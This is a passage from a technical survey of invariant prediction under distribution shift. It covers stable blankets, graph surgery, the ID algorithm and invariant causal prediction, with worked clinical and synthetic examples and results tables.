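In *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, Xiang (2026) studies such graphs in general. With hidden common causes, an unchanged mechanism for Y is not enough. Xiang's main construction also requires an unchanged mechanism for every variable connected to Y by a hidden common cause or a chain of them. This is stricter than necessary in some graphs. For example, aspirin use shares a hidden cause with cancer and the mechanism for aspirin use changes, but the empty set is still invariant.

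### From an effect back to its cause

The mechanism that produces an effect can be perfectly stable while the prediction of its cause changes. Let Y be a disease and X the result of a test, with P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2 in each of two clinics. If p is the share of patients who have the disease, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9·p / (0.9·p + 0.2·(1 − p))

In the first clinic, half the patients are ill, and the probability of disease after a positive result is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. In the second, a tenth are ill, and the probability is 0.09/0.27, or 33%. A model trained in the first clinic would predict an 82% chance of disease for patients who test positive in the second, where only a third of them are ill. After a negative result, the probability of disease is 11% in the first clinic and 1.4% in the second.

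The graph is E → Y → X. No input the clinics could record can block the direct arrow from E to Y, so no invariant set exists. But the mechanism Y → X is stable, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in both clinics, from 1:1 to 4.5:1 in the first and from 1:9 to 1:2 in the second. Anyone who knows the new base rate can therefore correct the prediction.

### Effects as safe inputs

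The overall distribution of Y can also shift while its own mechanism stays stable, if one of its causes changes. This happens in the running example if the noise in Y is fixed at variance 1 and only the variance of X1 changes, from 1 to 9. X2 is still Y + N(0, 1), and the graph is E → X1 → Y → X2.

A predictor that uses X2 alone has the same problem as the clinics. The variance of Y rises from 2 to 10, which raises the best weight on X2 from 2/3 to 10/11. When the predictor uses both X1 and X2, however, it has two estimates of Y with independent errors, each with variance 1 in both environments, so the best weights stay at (1/2, 1/2). The mean squared error is 0.5, half that of the rule "predict X1". An effect of Y can therefore be a safe and useful input if the predictor also uses X1, which blocks the path from E to Y.

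This example also shows a gap in Subbaswamy and colleagues' criterion for marked edges. Their theorem states that P(Y | Z) is stable if the mechanism of Y is stable and no open path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge. With X2 as the only input, the only path from Z to Y is the stable edge Y → X2, so the theorem implies that P(Y | X2) is invariant. But the weight on X2 changes from 2/3 to 10/11. The proof converts each open path from a changed mechanism into a path that starts at the tail of an unstable edge, but the variable at the tail may not be an input. Here the change reaches Y through X1, which the predictor doesn't use. Tracing paths from E instead of from the inputs avoids this mistake.

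### The stable blanket

The running example allowed X2 as an additional input, whereas the cancer example with smoking unrecorded did not allow chest pain. Pfister and colleagues give a general rule for graphs without hidden common causes. They begin with the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. In a single environment no further variable adds any information about Y once these are known. To obtain the stable blanket, one first discards every child of Y whose own mechanism changes, together with all descendants of such a child. The stable blanket consists of

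- the parents of Y,
- the children of Y that remain, and
- the other parents of those remaining children.

A changed child C is discarded because using it, or anything downstream of it, opens the path E → C ← Y. No other input can close this path because nothing lies between E and C. If the child's mechanism is stable, E can reach it only through other variables, as in E → W → C ← Y. Using C opens this path too, but adding W, another parent of C, to the inputs closes it. The other parents also make the prediction more accurate. For example, someone who knows whether a patient takes aspirin can infer more from the absence of chest pain.

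Under this rule, every path to Y is closed. If a path reaches Y through a parent, that parent closes it. If it reaches Y through a retained child, either the child or the child's other parent closes it. If it reaches Y through a discarded child, it contains a collider that is discarded along with all its descendants, so no input opens it.

An example adapted from Pfister and colleagues shows what the extra inputs are worth. A quantity I is constant within each environment but differs between them, and all noise terms are independent with variance 1:

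X1 := noise,  Y := X1 + noise,  X2 := Y + I + noise,  X3 := Y + noise

The paper's printed equation for X3 also includes I, but this must be a mistake, because the discussion treats X3 as a safe input. The stable blanket is X1 and X3. Suppose I is −1 in one training environment and 1 in the other, and we fit a linear rule to the pooled data for each of several sets of inputs. The last column gives the mean squared error in a later environment with I = 10.

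| Inputs | Fitted rule | Error in training | Error at I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (parent) | X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2 | 0.67·X1 + 0.33·X2 | 0.67 | 11.7 |
| X1, X3 (stable blanket) | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.4·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0.4·X3 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

Leaving out X2 makes predictions only slightly worse in training, and it makes them better once I is above about 1.9 or below about −1.9. Pooled learning would produce nearly the same rule if the training environments differed more. With I at −10 and 10, the weight on X2 in the rule with three inputs would be only about 0.005. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, pooled regression shrinks the weights of all variables outside the stable blanket to zero as the interventions in the training data grow without limit. Their method is therefore most useful when the changes in training are weaker than those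 that come later.

Pfister and colleagues showed that the stable blanket has the lowest average error among invariant sets. Kühne and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that no predictor that avoids the discarded variables does better than the stable blanket in any environment, so the stable blanket never does worse than the parents alone. This is because it contains all the information about Y in the variables that are not discarded.

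But another of their examples shows that a discarded variable is not always dangerous. Y is a fair coin flip, and X2 is a child of Y whose mechanism may change in any way. X1 equals Y when X2 is 0, and when X2 is 1 it differs from Y with probability p. The stable blanket excludes both variables, so the best remaining prediction is a probability of 1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both variables has an error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. This limit holds because X1 differs from Y with probability at most p, however the mechanism of X2 changes. Requiring invariance is therefore cautious, and sometimes excludes inputs whose unreliability has a known limit.

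Hidden common causes complicate the choice further. Xiang gives a graph with eight inputs in which two sets, {X1, X3, X4, X5, X8} and {X1, X5, X6, X7}, each meet the conditions, and neither contains the other. A hidden cause can also add inputs to the stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues tested their approach on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and sensors at three positions. The target came from the infrared sensor at the first position, and the interventions affected the sensors at the third. In the graph they drew from the device's partial documentation, the stable blanket contained only the lamp setting. But the sensors remained dependent given the lamp setting, which suggested a hidden common cause such as background light. When that cause is added to the graph, the two sensors at the second position belong to the stable blanket, and predictors that used them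 had a lower error.

The stable blanket also depends on which mechanisms change. If none do, it is the whole Markov blanket, and if all do except Y's, it is just the parents. Gu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it shrinks to the parents once the mechanisms change for every child of Y that has no other child of Y among its ancestors. Y's other children descend from these, so they are excluded too. Methods that infer the parents from invariance rely on changes this varied. When the set still includes variables other than the parents, Gu and colleagues call it the "pragmatic direct causes" of Y, and they guarantee its validity only for new environments in which the same variables change as before.

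When only X1 varies in the running example, the stable blanket includes X2, and the rule "average X1 and X2" has an error of 0.5. If a new environment then replaces X2 with pure noise of variance 1, while X1 has variance 9, the error rises to 3.5, compared with 1 for "predict X1". A modeller who is sure of the list of changes should use the whole stable blanket, while one who suspects that other effects of Y may change has reason to use only the parents of Y.

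When the graph is unknown, as it often is, stabilised regression (Pfister and colleagues) can be used instead. It fits a separate regression for each set of inputs, scores each one on how little it varies between environments and how well it predicts, and averages those that pass both tests. Kühne and colleagues applied a version for yes-or-no targets to data from three training environments in the light tunnel. Without knowledge of the graph, it selected the lamp setting and the two sensors at the second position. They caution that even with unlimited data such a method may not recover the stable blanket, because a set of inputs can be invariant in all the training environments but not in a later one.

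## Removing known unstable mechanisms from a predictor

A modeller who knows the causal graph and which mechanisms vary does not have to search the data for invariant sets. The simplest precaution is to leave out any input that the changes make unreliable. Kühne and colleagues describe an example from US consumer credit. An applicant's credit score partly reflects cards that the applicant may use but does not have to pay for, such as a spouse's. Some companies sell places on strangers' well-kept accounts, which raises the buyer's score without making them more likely to repay. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts, but after warnings that this might break lending rules, it only reduced their weight. Ignoring them does not measurably affect overall accuracy, but it makes scores less accurate for applicants with at most two accounts of their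 own.

Discarding inputs can remove useful information, and sometimes it leaves nothing to predict from. For such cases, Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed graph surgery, which removes the unstable mechanism from the calculation but keeps the inputs.

### Deleting the prescription policy

The lung cancer example shows how this works. Let T stand for cancer, C for chest pain, A for aspirin use and K for smoking, which is unrecorded. Only the prescription policy P(A | K) varies between hospitals. Suppose that in the hospital that supplies the training data

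- 30% of patients smoke,
- 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have cancer,
- 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin, and
- among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain. Without aspirin, both figures double.

A second hospital reverses the policy, so that 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers take aspirin. Everything else is the same.

Aspirin use is a sign of smoking in the first hospital and of not smoking in the second, so 14% of the patients who take it have cancer in the first and 6% in the second. Pain alone is also an unstable input, as 27% of patients in pain have cancer in the first hospital and 33% in the second. Aspirin relieves pain, so a patient in pain is less likely to be taking it, which makes pain informative about smoking too. A patient who has pain and takes aspirin has a 40% chance of cancer in the first hospital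 and a 22% chance in the second. Only the base rate of cancer, 9.5%, is the same in both, as the separation criterion implied.

Surgery starts from the causal factorisation. Since K is unrecorded, one sums over its values:

P(T, A, C) = Σ_K P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

The only unstable term is P(A | K). Deleting it corresponds to a hypothetical intervention, written do(A), that sets each patient's aspirin use to the value it actually has. Nobody's treatment changes, but in the altered model aspirin use no longer depends on smoking. The sum over K now gives just P(T), and therefore

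P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

For the patient with pain who takes aspirin, the product is 0.095 × 0.4 = 0.038 with cancer and 0.905 × 0.1 = 0.0905 without it. The predicted probability of cancer is 0.038/0.1285, or 30%. Data from the second hospital would give the same answer, because neither P(T) nor P(C | T, A) depends on the policy.

The 30% figure would be correct in a hospital that gave aspirin to smokers and non-smokers equally often, but it is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. Surgery makes the prediction rule invariant, but the rule's accuracy still varies with the policy. The next table shows the mean squared error of three rules, all fitted in the first hospital.

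| Policy | All inputs | Surgery | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital (training) | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Second hospital | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Everyone takes aspirin | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.086 |

The error of surgery is at most 0.080 under every policy, so in this example surgery is always better than the base rate. The differences are small because cancer is rare and most patients get a low prediction from every rule.

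### The general procedure

For an arbitrary graph, graph surgery has four steps.

1. List the recorded variables whose mechanisms vary. Call them M.
2. For each subset Z of the other inputs, consider the distribution P(T | Z, do(M)). It is invariant because the intervention cuts every arrow from the environment.
3. Check whether the training data determine this distribution. If they do not, discard it.
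4. Fit the terms of each remaining formula with any suitable model, and keep the formula with the lowest error on held-out training data.

The third step is necessary because hidden common causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to calculate from ordinary data. The distribution under an intervention is identifiable if it is the same in every model with the given graph and data distribution. The ID algorithm, which Tian, Shpitser and Pearl developed in the 2000s, checks whether the distribution is identifiable and, if it is, returns a formula for calculating it from the data.

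The algorithm first groups variables connected by hidden common causes. In the example, A and T form one group because they share the cause K, and C forms its own group. The joint distribution splits into one factor per group, here P(A, T) and P(C | T, A). The algorithm can sum a variable out of its group's factor if none of the variable's children are in that group. A's only child, C, is in the other group, so the algorithm can sum P(A, T) over A to get P(T).

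If aspirin also affected the risk of lung cancer directly, T would be a child of A in the same group, and the algorithm would fail because the data could not separate aspirin's effect on cancer from smoking's. The search by Subbaswamy and colleagues would still return a formula, since it also tries interventions on T. These leave only P(C | T, A), which gives our patient a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% chance of cancer. This formula is invariant, but using it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer. A modeller should therefore check what the search returns before using it.

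Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their search returns only invariant predictors and that it finds a surgery predictor whenever one exists. They also show that surgery can reproduce every predictor that uses an invariant set. In their 2019 simulations of a linear version of the aspirin model, they compared surgery with a method that selects inputs by testing for invariance across ten environments. The correct choice was the empty set, but in 70% of 500 runs the method kept all the inputs, which made it equivalent to pooled regression. Surgery had the advantage of being given the correct graph. Kühne and colleagues also used a known graph in their 2026 simulations. The error of a regression on all variables again rose sharply as the interventions grew, while the error of a regression on the stable blanket stayed constant in the linear case.

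### Conditioning, intervening and computing counterfactuals

*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy et al., 2022) arranges invariant predictors in a hierarchy. The levels differ in how precisely their predictors can cut an unstable path, and greater precision requires stronger assumptions.

| Operation | What it cuts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
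| Conditioning on selected inputs | All paths through the discarded inputs, stable ones included | Data on the target and the inputs |
| Intervening on a variable | All arrows into that variable | Also a graph in which the result is identifiable |
| Computing a counterfactual | A single arrow into a variable | Also the form of the variable's equation |

In the aspirin example, conditioning means giving up both inputs, although the arrows from cancer and aspirin to pain are stable. Intervening on A cuts only the arrow from smoking to aspirin. But an intervention can also cut too much, when a variable has one unstable incoming arrow and another that is stable and useful. Let B be a blood value that depends on a disease severity Y and the dose D of some drug:

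Y := N(0, 1),  D := N(0, 1),  B := Y + λ·D + N(0, 1)

The drug's effect λ differs between hospitals. Conditioning on B would make the prediction depend on λ, and intervening on B would cut the arrows from both Y and D. Either way, the best invariant prediction of Y is 0, with a mean squared error of 1.

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same individual if one of its causes had been different. With a linear equation, the blood value without the drug is B − λ·D, which equals Y plus noise. Half of this value is the best prediction of Y, with an error of 0.5. Calculating the counterfactual requires knowing how the individual's noise enters the equation, which the graph and the distribution of B given its parents do not determine. Here, the noise is added to the other terms.

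One must also know λ in the new hospital. Assuming that λ is 1 when it is really 3 gives an error of 1.5, which is worse than ignoring B. In this model, a sample of doses and blood values from the new hospital would be enough to estimate λ without diagnoses, because D and Y are independent. The illustration by Subbaswamy and colleagues has a more serious problem. It uses the value that an effect of Y would have had if Y had been 0, and calculating that value requires knowing Y, which is what one wants to predict.

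The levels are nested, so an intervention can achieve anything that conditioning can, and a counterfactual can achieve anything that an intervention can. A failed search for an invariant set therefore does not prove that no invariant predictor exists.

### Which invariant predictor to use

Surgery usually allows more than one invariant predictor, because each subset Z of the stable inputs can give a different one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that the predictor using all the stable inputs does not always have the smallest worst-case error, even though those inputs together contain the most information.

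Their counterexample has the graph Y → M → X ← Y, in which only the mechanism of M varies. For example, let Y be a disease that 10% of patients have, M the laboratory that analyses a patient's sample, and X the result. The good laboratory reports a positive result for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The bad laboratory reports a positive result for half of patients, whether they are ill or healthy. Hospitals differ in how they divide samples between the two laboratories, and the choice may depend on how ill the patient seems.

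Surgery gives P(Y | X, do(M)) ∝ P(Y) · P(X | Y, M). The predicted probability of disease is 33% after a positive result from the good laboratory, 1.4% after a negative one, and 10% after any result from the bad laboratory. If every sample goes to the good laboratory, the mean squared error is 0.070, compared with 0.090 for always predicting the base rate of 10%. If a hospital instead sends the samples of ill patients to the bad laboratory and those of healthy patients to the good one, all the ill patients get a prediction of 10%, while a fifth of the healthy ones get 33%. The error is then 0.101, higher than for always predicting the base rate.

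The surgery estimator can also have the smaller worst-case error on the same graph. In the coin example of Kühne and colleagues, the stable blanket is empty and gives an error of 0.25, while the surgery estimator has an error of at most 0.09. Which predictor has the smaller worst-case error therefore depends on the strength of the mechanisms as well as on the graph.

Liu and colleagues assume that Y's own mechanism is stable and that there are no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, using all stable inputs gives the smallest worst-case error of any surgery predictor if no child of Y with a stable mechanism lies downstream of a child of Y with an unstable one. The laboratory example violates this condition because X, a child of Y with a stable mechanism, lies downstream of M. Where the condition holds, surgery with all stable inputs is the same as regression on the stable blanket.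 Kühne and colleagues reached the same condition in 2026. They proved that if it holds and interventions can also turn Y's unstable children into pure noise, no predictor of any kind has a smaller worst-case error than the stable blanket. They add that for every graph that violates the condition, some model exists in which the stable blanket is not the best choice.

An earlier claim went further. Subbaswamy and colleagues stated in 2019 that surgery has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors whenever its formula uses all the stable inputs, is identifiable and does not depend on the value of M. Their example is the front-door graph M → Z → T, in which a hidden variable U affects both M and T and the mechanism of M varies. No invariant set exists here, not even the empty one, but surgery works:

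P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σ_m P(T | M = m, Z) · P(M = m)

Both terms on the right change between environments, but their sum does not. However, the claim that this predictor is optimal is wrong. As a counterexample, let U take the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, let M be 0 or 1, and let Z equal M 90% of the time. T depends on Z and U as follows.

| | U = 1 | U = 2 | U = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
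| Z = 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Each row averages 0, so surgery always predicts 0. If a new environment sets M to 0 when U is 1 and to 1 when U is 2, the mean squared error of surgery is 2.8. A rule that always predicts 0.5 has an error of 2.25 in every environment, because T is always 1.5 away from 0.5. The theorem is about continuous variables, but adding a little noise to T and the other variables would hardly change these figures. The proof wrongly equates the distribution of T given Z in the new environment with the surgery formula. The two need not be equal when M depends on U.

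When the graph does not determine the best set of inputs, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case error of each candidate set. They prove that the worst case occurs when M is some fixed function of its parents, such as one that assigns ill people to the bad laboratory and healthy people to the good one. They train a neural network to find the function that maximises each set's error, and then choose the set whose maximum error is smallest. Many sets need no separate check because they lead to the same predictions.

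They applied the method to brain scans and other data from Alzheimer's patients to predict a score of everyday functioning, with seven age groups as environments. Of the 2²⁵ (about 34 million) sets of stable inputs, only 25,307 differed in this sense, which reduced the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The method's largest mean squared error across the test age groups was 0.89, compared with 1.07 for surgery with inputs chosen by held-out error and 1.40 for a model that used all inputs. The sets with the lowest held-out error tended to have higher worst-case error, which makes sense because held-out data from the training environments do not contain the policies that cause the largest errors. The study was small, though, with only three random splits and as few as 27 patients in an age group.

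*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) addresses the same problem without requiring the answer to be identifiable. It examines how badly any particular classifier could do in a new environment, given the training data and a graph with the unstable mechanisms marked. In one of its examples, a classifier that uses only the direct causes of the target is wrong 20% of the time everywhere. Another classifier, which is not restricted to causes and does not minimise the pooled error, is nearly optimal in every environment.

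### When the graph is wrong or only partly known

All these guarantees assume a correct graph, but in practice the graph is often partly a guess. Subbaswamy and colleagues drew one by hand to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. They assumed that the mechanisms for humidity, temperature and wind speed vary by season and that unrecorded factors related to the time of year affect several variables at once. In eight tests on a season left out of training, surgery had the lowest error three times. They report that it tended to beat ordinary regression in the third and fourth seasons, where regression did badly, but in the third season of the second year its error was 54.8, against 47.7 for regression. We cannot tell from these results whether the graph was wrong or the changes were too small for surgery to help.

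A missing common cause is particularly dangerous. In the aspirin example, doctors also prescribe aspirin for heart disease, which can cause chest pain, and the graph leaves this out. Suppose that, among patients without cancer who take aspirin, 30% of those with heart disease have chest pain and 5% of the others do. If a fifth of these patients have heart disease in one hospital, P(C | no T, A) is 10% there, as before. If four fifths have it in a second hospital, the probability there is 25%. The surgery formula then gives 30% when fitted in the first hospital and 14% when fitted in the second, so it is not invariant. With heart disease in the graph, the ID algorithm would have rejected the formula and left only the base rate. A modeller with data from both hospitals can notice the error by fitting the formula separately in each, but the fit would not reveal it with data from only one.

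*Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) measured how often such errors matter for a related task, deciding which causal effects in a linear model are identifiable. It tested 500 random six-variable graphs with deliberate mistakes. Omitting 10% of the hidden common causes did the most harm. About 3.5% of the effects then declared identifiable were not identifiable on the correct graph. Adding false common causes led to roughly half as many effects being wrongly declared identifiable, and its main effect was to make the method miss some effects it could have identified.

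Extra arrows are safer than missing ones because a graph with an extra arrow allows every model that the smaller graph allows, plus some others. A formula that is valid for the larger graph is therefore also valid for the smaller one. Extra arrows do reduce precision, though. In an experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), the outermost bounds on a causal effect were 0.01 and 0.41 with the correct graph. They widened to −0.23 and 0.59 with one false arrow and to −0.35 and 0.67 with two, but still enclosed the correct range.

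When the graph is learned from data, methods that assume it is known can select the wrong variables to control for without the user noticing, as *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) averages the predicted effects of an intervention over many plausible graphs rather than using one. Applying this to graph surgery would reduce the harm from a wrong graph, but the average might not be invariant, since some of its formulas may depend on the environment.

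*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) takes a stricter approach. It pools the data from all environments, adds the environment as a variable, and uses conditional independence tests to learn a partial graph, in which some arrowheads remain undetermined. The modeller then specifies which mechanisms to guard against, and the method accepts only formulas that are valid for every complete graph consistent with the partial one.

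They tested it by predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive-care patients from three hospitals. To create a known problem, they added an artificial variable, the time of day of laboratory tests, and associated morning tests with higher mortality in the first hospital and lower mortality in the third. The learned graph showed twelve variables whose mechanisms might differ between hospitals. The table gives the median performance of models trained in the first hospital, measured as the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

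| Mechanisms guarded against | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Admission type and test time | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All twelve | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guarding against everything that might have changed gave the worst results in all three hospitals, even though one of the changes was deliberately severe. The intermediate choice required medical judgement. Subbaswamy and Saria argued that a risk prediction should not be affected by changes in administrative routine but should respond to changes in physiology, which may reflect real differences in treatment. The intermediate choice outperformed the unguarded model by only 0.01 and 0.02 in the two new hospitals. They had also learned the graph from the data of all three hospitals, so the test does not show how well the method would work in a hospital whose data were not used to learn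 the graph.

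## Inferring causes from invariance across environments

Graph surgery uses a causal graph to determine which predictions are invariant. One can also reason in the opposite direction, from invariance in the data to the causes of the target Y. If the mechanism of Y is stable, Y's parents form an invariant set of inputs, so a set that is not invariant cannot be the set of parents. With enough variety between environments, this may rule out every candidate set but one.

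### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP), which has three steps.

1. For every set of inputs, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all environments. The test should reject a truly invariant set with a probability of at most α, for example 5%.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
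3. Report only the inputs that appear in all the sets that remain.

With probability at least 1 − α, every input in the report is a parent of Y. This is because the parents form an invariant set, which the test accepts with probability at least 1 − α. When the test accepts it, the set of parents is one of the sets in step 3, so any input that appears in all of those sets must be a parent.

With 20 inputs, ICP runs about a million tests, but the number of tests does not weaken its guarantee, which depends only on the test of the true parents. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from the list of reported causes.

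The reported set may also be empty (∅) even when Y has causes among the inputs. The running example X1 → Y → X2 shows when this happens. The variance of the noise in Y is now fixed at 1 unless the table states otherwise.

| What differs between environments | Invariant sets | ICP reports | Most accurate invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ∅, {X1}, {X2}, {X1, X2} | Nothing | {X1, X2} |
| Variance of X1 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | {X1, X2} |
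| Noise in X2 | ∅, {X1} | Nothing | {X1} |
| Variance of X1 and noise in X2 | {X1} | X1 | {X1} |
| Noise in Y | None | Nothing | None |

If the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, the empty set passes the test and ICP reports no causes, however closely the inputs are related to Y. This is always the case with only one environment. ICP also often reports no causes in small samples, because the test misses real differences and accepts too many sets. Two inputs that nearly duplicate each other, such as readings from two thermometers in one room, may each pass the test on their own. The accepted sets then have no input in common, and ICP reports no causes.

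### The parents as the smallest invariant set

ICP's guarantee limits false causes, but ICP can still omit true ones. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) proves a stronger result that describes all the invariant sets and rests on four premises.

1. The mechanism of Y is stable.
2. No hidden common cause links Y to the inputs.
3. The environments disturb every descendant of Y, so that any set containing a descendant gives a different distribution of Y in at least two environments.
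4. The environments disturb every parent of Y, so that any set missing a parent also gives a different distribution in at least two environments.

The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and no descendant of Y. The first two premises imply that the other non-descendants add no information about Y once the parents are known, so including them changes neither the prediction nor its invariance. The last two premises exclude all other sets.

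The parents are thus the smallest invariant set but usually not the only one. If the data include ten variables that are neither parents nor descendants of Y, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 invariant sets. A better test would not reduce this number, because all of these sets really are invariant.

The last two premises nearly assume what they are used to prove, so it matters when they hold. According to Patel, the third holds if, for each descendant of Y, some environment changes a mechanism on a directed path from Y to that descendant. For the fourth, some environment must shift the distribution of each parent given the other parents. In both cases the effects of the changes must not cancel out, and one cannot check this from the data.

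Patel uses all four premises to show that the parents are the smallest invariant set, but the third is unnecessary for that. The fourth premise implies that every invariant set contains all the parents, and the first two imply that the parents are themselves an invariant set. In the second row of the table, for example, nothing disturbs X2, so {X1, X2} is also invariant, but the smallest invariant set is still {X1}, and ICP still reports X1.

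The third premise matters for methods that choose the most accurate invariant set instead of the smallest. In the second row, these methods would wrongly select X2 as a cause. In the third row, they do better than ICP because they find X1 while ICP finds nothing.

### When a premise fails

If the mechanism of Y changes, ICP will usually reject every set, as in the last row of the table, and the user will learn that an assumption is wrong. But ICP can also report a false cause. Suppose two hospitals use different brands of a test kit, the brand has no effect on Y, and the mechanism of Y differs between the hospitals. Because each brand occurs in only one hospital, patients tested with the same brand cannot be compared across hospitals. A flexible test then has no basis for rejecting any set that includes the brand. Given enough data, it will reject every set without the brand, and ICP will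 report the brand as a cause.

Patel points out that invariance is meaningful only for input values that occur in all the environments compared. If the mechanism for Y is stable, a lack of shared values would not produce a false cause, because the test would also accept the true parents.

A hidden common cause can make ICP report the wrong variable. In the earlier model W → X1 → Y, an unrecorded variable H affects both X1 and Y. If only the variance of W changes, the invariant sets are {W} and {W, X1}. ICP therefore reports W, which affects Y only through X1, and omits X1, the only recorded parent of Y.

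The neural method of Gu and colleagues can wrongly identify an undisturbed effect of Y as a cause. They train a predictor against one critic per environment. Each critic is trained to predict the predictor's errors from only the inputs that the predictor uses. If the predictor is the best rule for these inputs in every environment, the critics cannot predict its errors and the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty is half the mean squared gap between the predictor and the best rule for each environment, averaged over environments. The method minimises the pooled squared error plus γ times this penalty, where the user chooses γ.

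In the second row of the table, averaging X1 and X2 reduces the error of "predict X1" from 1 to 0.5. Neither rule incurs a penalty, so the method includes X2 no matter how large γ is. If the noise variance of X2 also rises from 1 to 4 between the two environments, the best weight on X2 falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and any single rule that uses X2 incurs a penalty. Among linear rules that use X2, the lowest error is 0.71 and the penalty is 0.032, so the method drops X2 once γ exceeds about 8.9.

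Gu and colleagues require that, whenever adding some inputs would bias the prediction, the best rule for those inputs differs between at least two environments. They describe this as the minimal condition because, if it fails, two different sets of inputs both look invariant and could be told apart only by adding more environments.

If nothing disturbs a parent, ICP may miss it. Suppose Y := X1 + X3 + noise, where X3 is independent of X1 and has the same distribution in every environment. A test of {X1} then accepts the set, because X3 acts as part of the noise.

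Patel simulated this failure with 1,000 inputs, four of them parents of Y. When every interventional environment disturbed every parent, the average overlap between the set ICP's rule reported and the true set (the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.41. It fell to 0.15 when each parent was disturbed in only one environment, and to 0.03 when no environment disturbed any parent. The average number of false causes per run never exceeded 0.12, so the overlap fell mainly because ICP missed more of the true parents.

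Disturbing every parent may not be enough if Y levels off. A large shift in one parent can then push Y to its limit, where shifts in the others no longer affect it. (The function Patel uses to represent this case, tanh z + ½ sin 2z, is bounded, but because of the sine term it never actually levels off.)

### Testing for invariance

The 1 − α guarantee can fail if the test rejects the true parents too often, because the report can then contain false causes with probability above α. Patel measured how often several tests reject the true parents at a nominal rate of 0.05. The simulated data had ten inputs, five environments, samples of 2,000 and interventions that shift the mean of an input by 2. The last column gives the share of cases in which the test correctly rejected a set made up of the parents and one descendant.

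| Test | False rejections, linear Y | False rejections, unbounded nonlinear Y | False rejections, bounded nonlinear Y | Parents plus descendant rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors at similar predicted values | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, grouping by inputs | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.28 |

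The first two tests fail badly. The first fits one regression to the pooled data, groups observations with similar predicted values, and compares errors between environments within each group. But observations with the same predicted value can have very different inputs. If the regression fits some regions of the inputs worse than others, its errors differ between environments even though the mechanism of Y is the same.

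The generalised covariance measure predicts both Y and the environment from the inputs, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. When the interventions are strong, the inputs nearly reveal the environment, and the method's estimates become unreliable. Weakening the smoothing in the regression by a factor of 10,000 reduced the false rejection rate, but only to 0.133. Strong interventions make the estimates unreliable, but they are also what makes invariance informative about causes.

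Patel chose the last test. It fits a flexible regression, groups observations with similar inputs and compares the errors between environments within each group. It then shuffles the environment labels within the groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Each false rejection rate comes from 150 simulated datasets, so rates of 0.060 and 0.067 are compatible with a true rate of 0.05, while 0.087 is about two standard errors above it.

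The chosen test is better calibrated but less powerful. It detects an added descendant only 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the same regression without grouping. Low power does little harm to a rule that reports the smallest accepted set, but it would be a serious weakness for one that picks the most accurate.

To find the parents as the smallest invariant set, the test must also classify many sets correctly at once. Patel generated eight random models with eight inputs and three parents each, and checked whether the test accepted the parents and rejected all 37 smaller sets. It succeeded in 3 of the eight models with samples of 500, in 6 with 1,000 and in 7 with 2,000. With so few models, the upward trend is plausible but the individual success rates are very uncertain. Sets containing only the parents and one other non-descendant passed between 92% and 100% of the time, as the theorem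 predicts.

Recovery was harder with 1,000 inputs and four parents, even though a screening step first reduced the inputs to ten. The smallest accepted set exactly matched the parents in none of eight runs at a sample size of 250 and in three of eight at 2,000. Choosing the smallest accepted set fails if the test wrongly accepts even one input on its own. The test accepted an average of 0.8 single inputs out of ten at a sample size of 500, and none at 2,000.

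ICP's rule is to intersect all the accepted sets. At a sample size of 2,000 it produced no false causes, but at 1,000 it produced an average of 0.38 per run because the test sometimes rejected the true parents. The lasso, a standard method for selecting inputs in a pooled regression, found all four parents but added six false ones in each run. All these data are synthetic. Patel also tried to build a benchmark from real data, but the test was no longer calibrated on those data.

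### The cost of searching all subsets

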